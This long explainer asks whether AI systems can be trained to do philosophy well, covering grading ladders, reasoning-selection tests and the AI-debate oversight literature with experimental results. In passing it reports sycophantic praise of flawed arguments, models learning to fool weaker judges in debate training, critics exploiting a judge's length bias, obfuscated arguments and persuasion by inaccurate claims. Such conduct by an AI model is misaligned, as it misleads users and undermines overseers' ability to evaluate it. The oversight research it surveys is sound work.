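The graders at each stage must recognize philosophy better than their own. Adelstein thinks this is generally possible. For example, it is easier to see that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. One reader of Forethought's essay replied that this was not at all obvious.

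Adelstein is right about some kinds of philosophical work. Few people could have invented Gettier's example, but most philosophers who read it saw the problem at once. Similarly, a logician can follow Church's proof that Ayer's test of meaningfulness fails, even if they could not have discovered the proof themselves. But philosophers do not always recognize good work. They overlooked the importance of Russell's stopped clock for fifteen years, although they only had to notice it. Readers who admire Parfit usually know that other philosophers admire him.

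The premise is least convincing for essays that depend on weighing one theory's faults against another's. A reader who gives too much weight to simplicity will prefer an essay whose author made the same mistake. She could recognize the better essay only if she had the judgment that its author used to write it.

Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compares AI systems doing philosophy to image generators drawing hands. Image generators used to often draw hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Anyone can see that such a hand is wrong, so developers had quick and easy feedback, and Dai later noted that the hands had become much better. He argues that bad philosophy is much harder to recognize. A commenter replied that people would easily notice an AI system that was bad at philosophy and so would not trust it with important decisions. That seems true of obvious incompetence,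 but it is less clear that people would notice if a system wrote excellent essays while consistently giving one kind of consideration too much weight.

Small errors can also add up. If each stage of the ladder has a 95% chance of producing a model that is actually better than the last, the chance that ten stages in a row succeed is about 60%, and for twenty it is about 36%. One failure need not ruin the process if later graders notice it, but those graders learned what good philosophy is from the models that made the mistake. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, was sceptical that models could grade their successors as well as the plan requires.

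Adelstein proposes building several ladders with different models and trusting the answers they converge on. This would expose mistakes unique to one ladder, but not those they all inherited from the same books or philosophers. He also acknowledges that the ladders might never converge. A perfectly skilled Kantian, who believes that reason imposes duties on us, may be no better or worse a philosopher than a perfectly skilled utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being. Graders who reward only skill would then have no reason to prefer either.

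He does not think this is likely, because competent biologists can see that the theory of evolution is true, and sufficiently competent philosophers might similarly see that a moral theory is true. But biologists can examine fossils and compare DNA, which may be why competent biologists reach the same conclusion.

### Selecting ways of reasoning

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, has proposed a plan that does not need anyone to grade philosophy. As Adelstein describes it, the plan works like this:

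1. Developers build several extremely capable AI systems with different *epistemic constitutions*, which are broad approaches to forming beliefs. One system might put a lot of weight on intuitions about cases, another on general principles, and a third on simplicity.
2. They test the systems on questions with answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and forecasting.
3. They ask the most successful systems philosophical questions, and trust what these systems say.

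Adelstein calls Shulman's plan arguably the most promising. Its great advantage is that the tests reward systems for being right rather than for impressing a judge. The tests could even help with an old dispute over whether simple theories are more likely to be true. Bach assumes they are, and the tests could show whether systems that prefer simple theories do better in science.

The plan fails if the best way to reason about checkable questions is not the best way to reason about philosophy, a possibility Adelstein raises himself. Science may only require finding the simplest theory that fits the data, but a moral theory may also need to start from the right intuitions. Suppose two systems reason identically, except that one trusts moral verdicts about cases more than moral principles, and the other does the opposite. They might disagree about whether it is wrong to push the hiker in front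 of the boxcar, but they would do equally well on tests of physics and forecasting, so the tests would not favour either answer.

In the comments on Forethought's essay, a reader argued that we should not rely only on extrapolating from checkable questions, because we can also ask whether the rules a system follows seem reasonable in themselves. Adelstein suggested adding some philosophical questions whose answers we are confident of. The reader thought this was an improvement, but said we would still need a philosophical method to decide which answers to include. We could use these questions to reject systems that make gross errors, such as concluding that pointless agony is good, but we could not safely include the controversial questions that people want the systems to help with.

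The tests could also include questions that were once philosophical and later became scientific, such as whether matter is made of atoms. Developers would give a system only what people knew before the question was settled, then measure its confidence in the right answer. These questions seem closer to philosophy than ordinary forecasts do. But observation eventually settled them, so a system that does well on them might still do badly on questions that observation cannot settle.

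### When plausible philosophies conflict

Dai has a more general objection to training AI systems to write philosophy that people find plausible. People who are confused about philosophy can come to find very different views plausible, depending on where they start and what they read next. Analytic, continental and non-Western philosophers have all thought carefully for generations, yet they find different and sometimes incompatible views convincing. If developers reward a system for plausibility, its conclusions may depend on its graders' tradition, and there is little assurance that those conclusions will be true.

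Dai's objection applies even if the graders are honest and the model does not deceive them. A strong optimizer makes the problem worse. Dai warns that AI systems may become better at inventing plausible arguments and persuading people of them than at finding true ones, which could slow philosophy down. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he adds that human evaluation does not seem safe against systems that are better than any human at inventing persuasive arguments.

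Suppose a model writes 1,000 essays, of which 10 contain a sound new argument and 990 contain a subtly flawed one. A good grader approves 90% of the sound essays and 5% of the flawed ones. She will approve 9 sound essays and about 50 flawed ones, so most of the essays she rewards are flawed. As the model learns from her decisions, it will write more flawed essays of the kind she fails to detect.

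One could object that everyone has to rely on plausibility, since philosophers can ultimately choose among their own ideas only by asking which seem right. Dai answers that developers should train a system by some other method, have independent reasons to expect it to be good at philosophy, and then use people's judgments only to look for mistakes. Their approval is better evidence if the system has had no practice at pleasing them. Shulman's proposal roughly fits this approach, but the ladder does not.

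### The argument from evolution

Adelstein has another reason for optimism, which can be set out as follows:

1. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for having true beliefs about philosophy.
2. People nevertheless know some philosophical truths.
3. So a process can produce philosophical knowledge without checking anyone's philosophical answers.
4. Developers can aim at philosophical skill more directly than evolution did, so they should be able to produce at least as much of it.

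His examples of philosophical knowledge include that the external world is real, that logical positivism is false, and that average utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize average well-being, is wrong. Evolution didn't select people for rejecting logical positivism, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which they later used on philosophy.

The rejection of logical positivism is the best of these examples, but it is a special case. Berlin and Church refuted versions of the positivists' principle with logic, which people can practise on problems with clear answers. This supports the hope that skill in logic carries over to philosophy, but it is little evidence of whether people can learn to weigh theories against each other.

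Other examples are more doubtful. Adelstein claims to know the answer to the *Sleeping Beauty* problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Adelstein says one-third, since only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. Others say one-half, because the coin is fair and Beauty always knew that she would wake up. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* complains that people stubbornly defend one-third even when it leads to absurd conclusions. At least one side is wrong, although both have the same evolved ability to reason and may feel equally sure. So premise 2 is true of some questions, but people cannot always tell which ones.

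Critics of objective morality use the first premise to reach the opposite conclusion. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that if evolution shaped our moral attitudes without regard to independent moral truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our attitudes matched those truths. For example, we may believe that we have special duties to our children because people who cared for their children had more descendants. Adelstein can reply that we have used reason to correct some of our evolved attitudes. But reasoning about ethics must start from some moral judgments, and if most of those are wrong, making them consistent may not help. Adelstein accepts that this is possible.

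Premise 4 depends on what developers aim at. They would like to reward philosophical skill, but in practice they reward high grades. Evolution did not select views of free will for being plausible or true, so it had no tendency to favour persuasive mistakes about free will. Training a system to impress philosophers on that subject does tend to favour them. The argument from evolution therefore supports training general reasoning and hoping that it extends to philosophy, but it does not answer Dai's objection to rewarding plausible essays. Adelstein himself gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

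### What people would endorse on reflection

Because some ethical questions may have no objectively correct answer, Carlsmith sets a different aim in his January 2026 essay. He wants AI systems to do *human-like philosophy*, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He divides the task in two:

- *Capability* is being good at this kind of philosophy.
- *Disposition* is actually doing it, instead of some other kind.

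A system could be capable of good philosophical reasoning without being disposed to use it. It might be able to find the flaw in a user's argument for eating meat, but praise the argument because its training rewarded agreeable answers. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable by default, so he worries more about disposition. Dai is less confident about capability, and fears that AI systems could surpass people in most fields while lagging in philosophy. The distinction also matters for testing, because a system that does well in a philosophy exam may reason differently when nobody has asked it to do philosophy.

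Carlsmith thinks philosophy may be harder to evaluate than even long-range forecasting. Nobody can yet check a prediction about 2050, but developers can test the same system on predictions about next month, or about past events it has not read about. If it does well, they have some reason to trust its longer forecasts. Philosophy, and especially ethics, has no short-term versions of its questions that experience will answer. Developers can observe what philosophers come to agree on, but philosophers could agree and still be wrong.

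Carlsmith's aim changes what counts as feedback. If a question about free will has an answer that does not depend on us, a grader's approval is only a substitute for that answer. But if the aim is to treat pigs in a way people would endorse on reflection, people's reactions are direct evidence of what they would endorse. This evidence is imperfect because people may reject a quick reaction once they reflect on it. Developers would need to know what people think after they have learned the facts, heard the objections and had time to change their minds.

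Developers could even turn this into a verifiable reward. Suppose 200 people say whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, spend a month reading and discussing the question, and then answer again. An AI system predicts each person's final answer, and developers grade its predictions with a Brier score. Adelstein similarly suggests that if moral truths depend on our attitudes, AI systems should find them easier to discover, because we can verify what we would care about in other circumstances.

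It is only partly verifiable, however, because a month is a short time and nobody can observe what people would think after a thousand years of ideal reflection. Reflection also did not stop the order of the cases from influencing participants' judgments in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, so two groups who discussed the same arguments in different orders might end up with different views. The system must stay out of the discussion, or it could improve its score by persuading people of the answers it had predicted.

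Carlsmith describes a more serious version of this problem. Suppose an advanced AI system must judge whether a way of influencing people is manipulative. It can predict that people will say yes if it explains the situation one way and no if it explains it another. Asking them does not settle the question, because the system has to decide which explanation is fair, and that is part of the same question. People would have to agree on what counts as good reflection before their feedback could help.

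They would also have to decide whose reflection counts. Carlsmith accepts that different people might reach different conclusions no matter how long they think, and compares this to the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Dai sees an unattractive choice between imposing one philosophical tradition on everyone and having AI systems reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, including the many that must be wrong.

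Carlsmith recommends collecting excellent examples of people extending a concept to a new case when they have to act, not just when they are writing a paper. For example, a doctor may have to decide what honesty requires when a confused patient asks about a dead spouse. Such examples would show a model how thoughtful people reason in practice, though somebody would still have to judge which examples are excellent. He also suggests inspecting how a model reached its conclusion, which could provide process feedback when nobody can check the conclusion itself. Finally, he suggests *scalable oversight*, methods such as debate between AI systems that help people supervise work they could not evaluate alone. Dai finds the published results underwhelming so far and expects the methods to face special difficulties in philosophy.

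## Can debate or self-play give philosophy a way to win?

The rules of the board game Go determine who wins, so developers can train a system to play it by *self-play*, in which the system improves by competing against copies of itself. A system that writes essays about free will needs a grader instead, and the grader may be wrong.

In a simple form of self-play, two copies of a program play a game to the end. If Black wins, training makes Black's moves more likely in similar positions and White's less likely. This penalizes any good moves White made, but over millions of games, good moves appear in wins more often than bad ones do. Nobody has to say which moves were good. The opponent improves as fast as the player, so the games stay challenging. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of Go and became much stronger than any human player.

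Copies of the same program can share a weakness that none of them exploits. In 2023, researchers reported a strategy that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, but that human amateurs could easily beat. KataGo clearly lost those games, so the weakness was plain to see.

No rule says who has won an argument about free will. The nearest thing in philosophy is a kind of game that logicians invented.

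### Logic as a game

Starting in the 1950s, the German logicians Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed *dialogue games*, in which a defender asserts a formula and a challenger attacks it. The main rules are roughly these:

- A player who asserts "A and B" must be ready to assert whichever of the two the other player picks.
- A player who asserts "A or B" must be ready to assert one of them, but may choose which.
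- To attack "if A then B", a player asserts A. The other player must then assert B or attack A.
- To attack "not A", a player asserts A. The other player can reply only by attacking A.
- Nobody can attack a simple statement, meaning one without logical parts. The defender may assert a simple statement only if the challenger has already asserted it.
- A player who has no permitted move loses.

Consider an argument about Smith, the job applicant in Gettier's case. If Smith's belief is true only by luck, he lacks knowledge. It is true only by luck. So he lacks knowledge. The defender asserts all this as one statement, "if these premises are true, Smith lacks knowledge", and the game goes as follows:

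1. The challenger attacks by asserting the two premises together.
2. The defender asks for each premise separately, and the challenger has to assert both.
3. The defender attacks the first premise by asserting that Smith's belief is true only by luck. The rules allow this because the challenger has just said the same thing.
4. The challenger has to assert that Smith lacks knowledge.
5. The defender can now assert that too, and the challenger has no move left.

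In these games, the defender has a *winning strategy*, a way to win whatever the challenger does, exactly when the formula is logically valid. Which logic it is valid in depends on the rules. Suppose the defender asserts "Smith knows or Smith does not know", and the challenger asks which. The defender can't say "Smith knows", because the challenger hasn't said it, so the defender has to say "Smith does not know". The challenger attacks this by asserting "Smith knows".

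Under Lorenzen's stricter rules, which yield *intuitionistic logic*, the defender may answer only the latest open attack, and is now stuck. In this logic, nobody may assert "A or B" without being able to establish one of the two. Under looser rules, the defender can win by going back and changing the earlier answer to "Smith knows", which the challenger has just asserted. These rules yield classical logic, the kind most philosophy students learn.

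This is a real win condition, and a computer could act as referee. But the defender can win without the premises being true. In the game about Smith, the challenger asserted both premises only because the rules required it. The defender would win in the same way if we replaced "lacks knowledge" with "is a teapot" in the first premise and the conclusion. Self-play at dialogue games could therefore make a system very good at judging whether conclusions follow, but not at judging premises. It also could not settle the dispute between intuitionistic and classical logic, since the players must choose the rules before they start.

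### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for questions in ordinary language:

1. Two copies of an AI system see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. The game is *zero-sum*, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Training makes the winner's way of arguing more likely.

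After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The hope is that it will have learned to give answers it could defend against an equally capable opponent.

In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to compare everything about the two places, because the debaters have narrowed the dispute to how long it takes to get a passport.

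The narrowing is easiest to follow in mathematics. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. There are 168 below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 169. She then has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The correct figures are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half, and they repeat the process. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For primes below a billion, about thirty rounds are enough.

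If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one reply, Alice can be sure of winning when:

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still sides with Alice

Longer debates add layers of "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect players and enough turns, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in the large class PSPACE. This class includes finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. Without a debate, the same judge could check proposed answers only to problems in the class NP, which most experts believe is smaller. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because human judges are not algorithms and AI systems do not play perfectly.

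The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This is true in the primes example, because a wrong total must contain a wrong part, and Bob needs to find only one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that where a suitable set of rules exists, the side with the correct answer can expect the higher payoff, which is a formal reason to train by self-play. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that few problems come as two-player zero-sum games, so someone has to turn the problem into a game in which the truth wins.

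### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater might win by making an argument too complicated to refute. Suppose Alice presents a 500-step argument that a bridge is safe. Bob has good reason to think it is unsafe, so some step must be wrong, but he cannot find it. Alice may not know where the mistake is either. Beth Barnes described this problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

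Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

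If all 500 steps have to be right and are independent, Bob can assign each a 99% chance of being right and still assign the whole argument less than 1%. To defeat him, Alice has to show that a particular probability is wrong, which she can't reliably do if she doesn't know where the argument fails.

This protection also makes correct arguments lose if they are unstable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities have large effects on the conclusion. If Bob should have said 99.99% for each step, the argument is about 95% likely to be right, so a small difference in each probability reverses the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only if the argument is *stable*. In July 2026 they published a version with a new definition of stability, because the earlier one had led to an error in their main theorem.

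Philosophical arguments are often unstable in this sense. An argument with ten independent premises is 60% likely to be sound if each premise is 95% likely to be true, but only 35% likely if each is 90% likely. Few philosophers could say whether a premise about knowledge or free will is 95% or 90% likely to be true.

The theory also treats a person's answer as correct once the debaters reach a claim small enough for that person to judge. That is reasonable for a claim about a single prime number, but much less so for the claims that philosophical disputes depend on.

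### Parfit's mere addition argument

Derek Parfit's *mere addition* argument, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is short enough that obfuscation is not a problem. It compares three possible worlds. In the numbers below, any life rated above zero is worth living.

| World | People and their well-being | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 100, and another million at 40 | 140 million | 70 |
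| B | 2 million people at 80 | 160 million | 80 |

The two groups in A+ live on separate continents and do not know about each other. A slightly simplified version of the argument is:

1. A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living, and this harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+, because its people are better off in total and on average, and they are all equal.
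3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.
4. So B is better than A.

The same reasoning applies to B and a still larger world, and so on. Eventually it implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than A. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

Suppose Alice defends the argument and Bob attacks it. Bob starts by denying that people are better off on average in B than in A+. Alice points out that the average of 100 and 40 is 70, which is less than 80. Every competent judge can check this and will give the same verdict. If Bob is an AI system in training, it will learn not to make this mistake.

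Bob then attacks the third premise, as the philosopher Larry Temkin has. He says that "better than" may be circular, with B better than A+ and A better than B. Alice replies that someone with such preferences would pay a little to swap A+ for B, pay again to swap B for A, and then accept A+ in exchange for A, ending up where they started but with less money. Temkin would have more to say, but suppose Bob gives up this objection.

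That leaves the first premise. Bob says A+ is worse than A because the average falls from 100 to 70. Alice answers that by this standard, it would be better to add one person in torment, at −100, than to add the extra people in A+, since that lowers the average by only about 0.0002. Bob drops the appeal to averages and says that A+ is worse just because some people in it are much worse off than others. Alice says that nobody in A+ suffers from the inequality, and that removing the extra people would not help anyone. Bob agrees, but still thinks A+ is worse.

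The debate has worked as intended. It has eliminated an arithmetical mistake and a bad principle, and has narrowed the dispute to whether A+ is worse than A. But the judge already knows every relevant fact about the two worlds and must decide by intuition, and people's intuitions about this differ. A judge who finds the extra lives harmless will declare Alice the winner, and one who dislikes the inequality will choose Bob.

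Self-play would then train a system to defend whichever answer its judge prefers. Using many judges would not solve this, because the system would learn what the majority thinks. It also does not help if lies are harder to defend than to refute, because Alice and Bob may both be sincere.

### Experiments with known answers

Researchers nearly always test debate on questions with known answers, so they can count how often the judge is right. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who had not read the story, saw only their arguments and short quotations guaranteed to be genuine. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single adviser,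 who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate between people worked better than consultancy, but debate between copies of GPT-4 did not.

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported a clear benefit with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, while making a single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. This is good evidence that the debater defending the true answer has an advantage when an opponent can answer back and both sides can quote from the story.

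Later experiments used topics on which the judges already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges were right.

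| Experiment | Judges | Without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

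Debate did better than a single adviser every time. In the experiment on COVID-19, when an adviser argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the true one, only about half of the judges kept their answer. An opponent gives judges some protection against this. Debate also left people better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after hearing a single adviser (lower is better). But someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so even the judges who saw debates did only slightly better than chance.

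The largest gains came from the experiments in which debaters could prove their claims by quoting a story the judge could not see. In the mere addition debate, nobody has hidden information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again beat consultancy when the adviser was assigned a random side. But Carro and colleagues report that debate without hidden information did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

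AI judges in the 2026 experiment also gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a debate as a group, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In groups of different models, they gave way more often when they were wrong. The result for similar judges may be a concern for philosophers who all had the same training.

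### Training systems to win

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained by self-play. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters by self-play, again on questions about long texts, and AI judges became more accurate as a result. Training single advisers to persuade judges did not improve the judges' accuracy.

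In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, its author got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

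Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The gain is small, but the model kept most of it as training continued, which matters when nobody has an answer key for deciding when to stop.

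But the critic could fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They could tell that the critic was winning unfairly because they knew which solutions were right. If a critic of philosophical theories won every debate, it might be exploiting the judge, or all the theories might be wrong.

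Self-play does not always help, even on problems with answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that self-play against a judge without reference answers made a model's mistakes more convincing without making its answers more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares four games for supervising AI systems. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the system, but all four games became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

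### Debates on questions without answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closer to philosophy in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether advanced AI is a threat to humanity. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. In one format, it judged each question 24 times, with every model arguing both sides.

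The judge's decisions on the same question agreed about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge mostly followed opinions it already had. That is plausible, but one side may also have had the better case on many questions, and these explanations are hard to tell apart without an answer key. Either way, a system trained against this judge would gain more by learning which side the judge favoured than by arguing better. When the models could choose a side after reading a description of the judge, they tended to choose the one the judge seemed likely to prefer.

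Speaking second in each round also usually gave a debater a significant advantage. Once developers notice this, they can correct for it by having the debaters write at the same time.

The models won more often when they argued for the view they had expressed before the debate. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another AI model compared single arguments without seeing the debates, it rated the arguments against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Unlike in mathematics, researchers could not check whether the debate results or the ratings were closer to the truth, and a view that a model states consistently may still be wrong.

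### Winning without being right

Skill at persuasion can be very different from good judgment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the proposals and spent about eight hours researching them. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

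The systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the systems to the speed and length of human replies, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

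These conversations were one-to-one, so no opponent could point out false claims. The results are therefore a warning about single advisers more than about debate. But an opponent helps only by showing the judge that a claim is false, and Bob cannot quote a document to show that the first premise of the mere addition argument is false.

Truth may also give less of an advantage when people are unsure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems persuaded people of true and false answers equally well when those people started with little confidence. False answers did worse only with people who started out confident of the truth. The advantage of truth was also smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones, and may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. On a question like mere addition, many thoughtful judges are unsure, and those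 who are confident disagree with each other.

### What debate could still do for philosophers

Debate is more promising as a source of objections than as a way to decide who is right. Philosophers took fifteen years to see that Russell's stopped clock was a problem for the definition of knowledge, and an author may wait months for a referee's comments. A system rewarded for finding counterexamples could search for them within minutes of an author proposing a definition. A second system could look for the best reply to each, so the author would not waste time on weak objections. Some objections, such as Church's proof against Ayer's test of meaningfulness, are pure logic, and a computer could check them. For others, the author would still have to judge the counterexample. Using different models for the two roles would be sensible, since copies of one model may overlook the same objections.

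Debaters can also expose inconsistencies. Medieval logicians practised a form of disputation where one player accepted a statement, usually a false one, and then answered questions about it while the questioner tried to force a contradiction. An AI system could play the questioner with someone who accepts all three premises of the mere addition argument but rejects its conclusion. A judge can verify a contradiction without sharing either side's intuitions, but the contradiction doesn't show which belief the person should give up.

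A collection of debates could show which premises a disagreement depends on. Suppose 100 philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion. After a debate, 70 of them might reject the first premise, 10 the second and 20 the third. The last 20 may have no objection to adding people with worse lives, so further argument about inequality would not address their disagreement. They would need to discuss whether one outcome can be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

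Researchers could then check whether people reject the conclusion because of the premises they say are false. If a philosopher comes to accept the first premise but still rejects the conclusion, now by rejecting the third premise, the disagreement probably didn't depend on the first. An AI system could predict such changes, and developers could score its predictions without knowing whether B is better than A.
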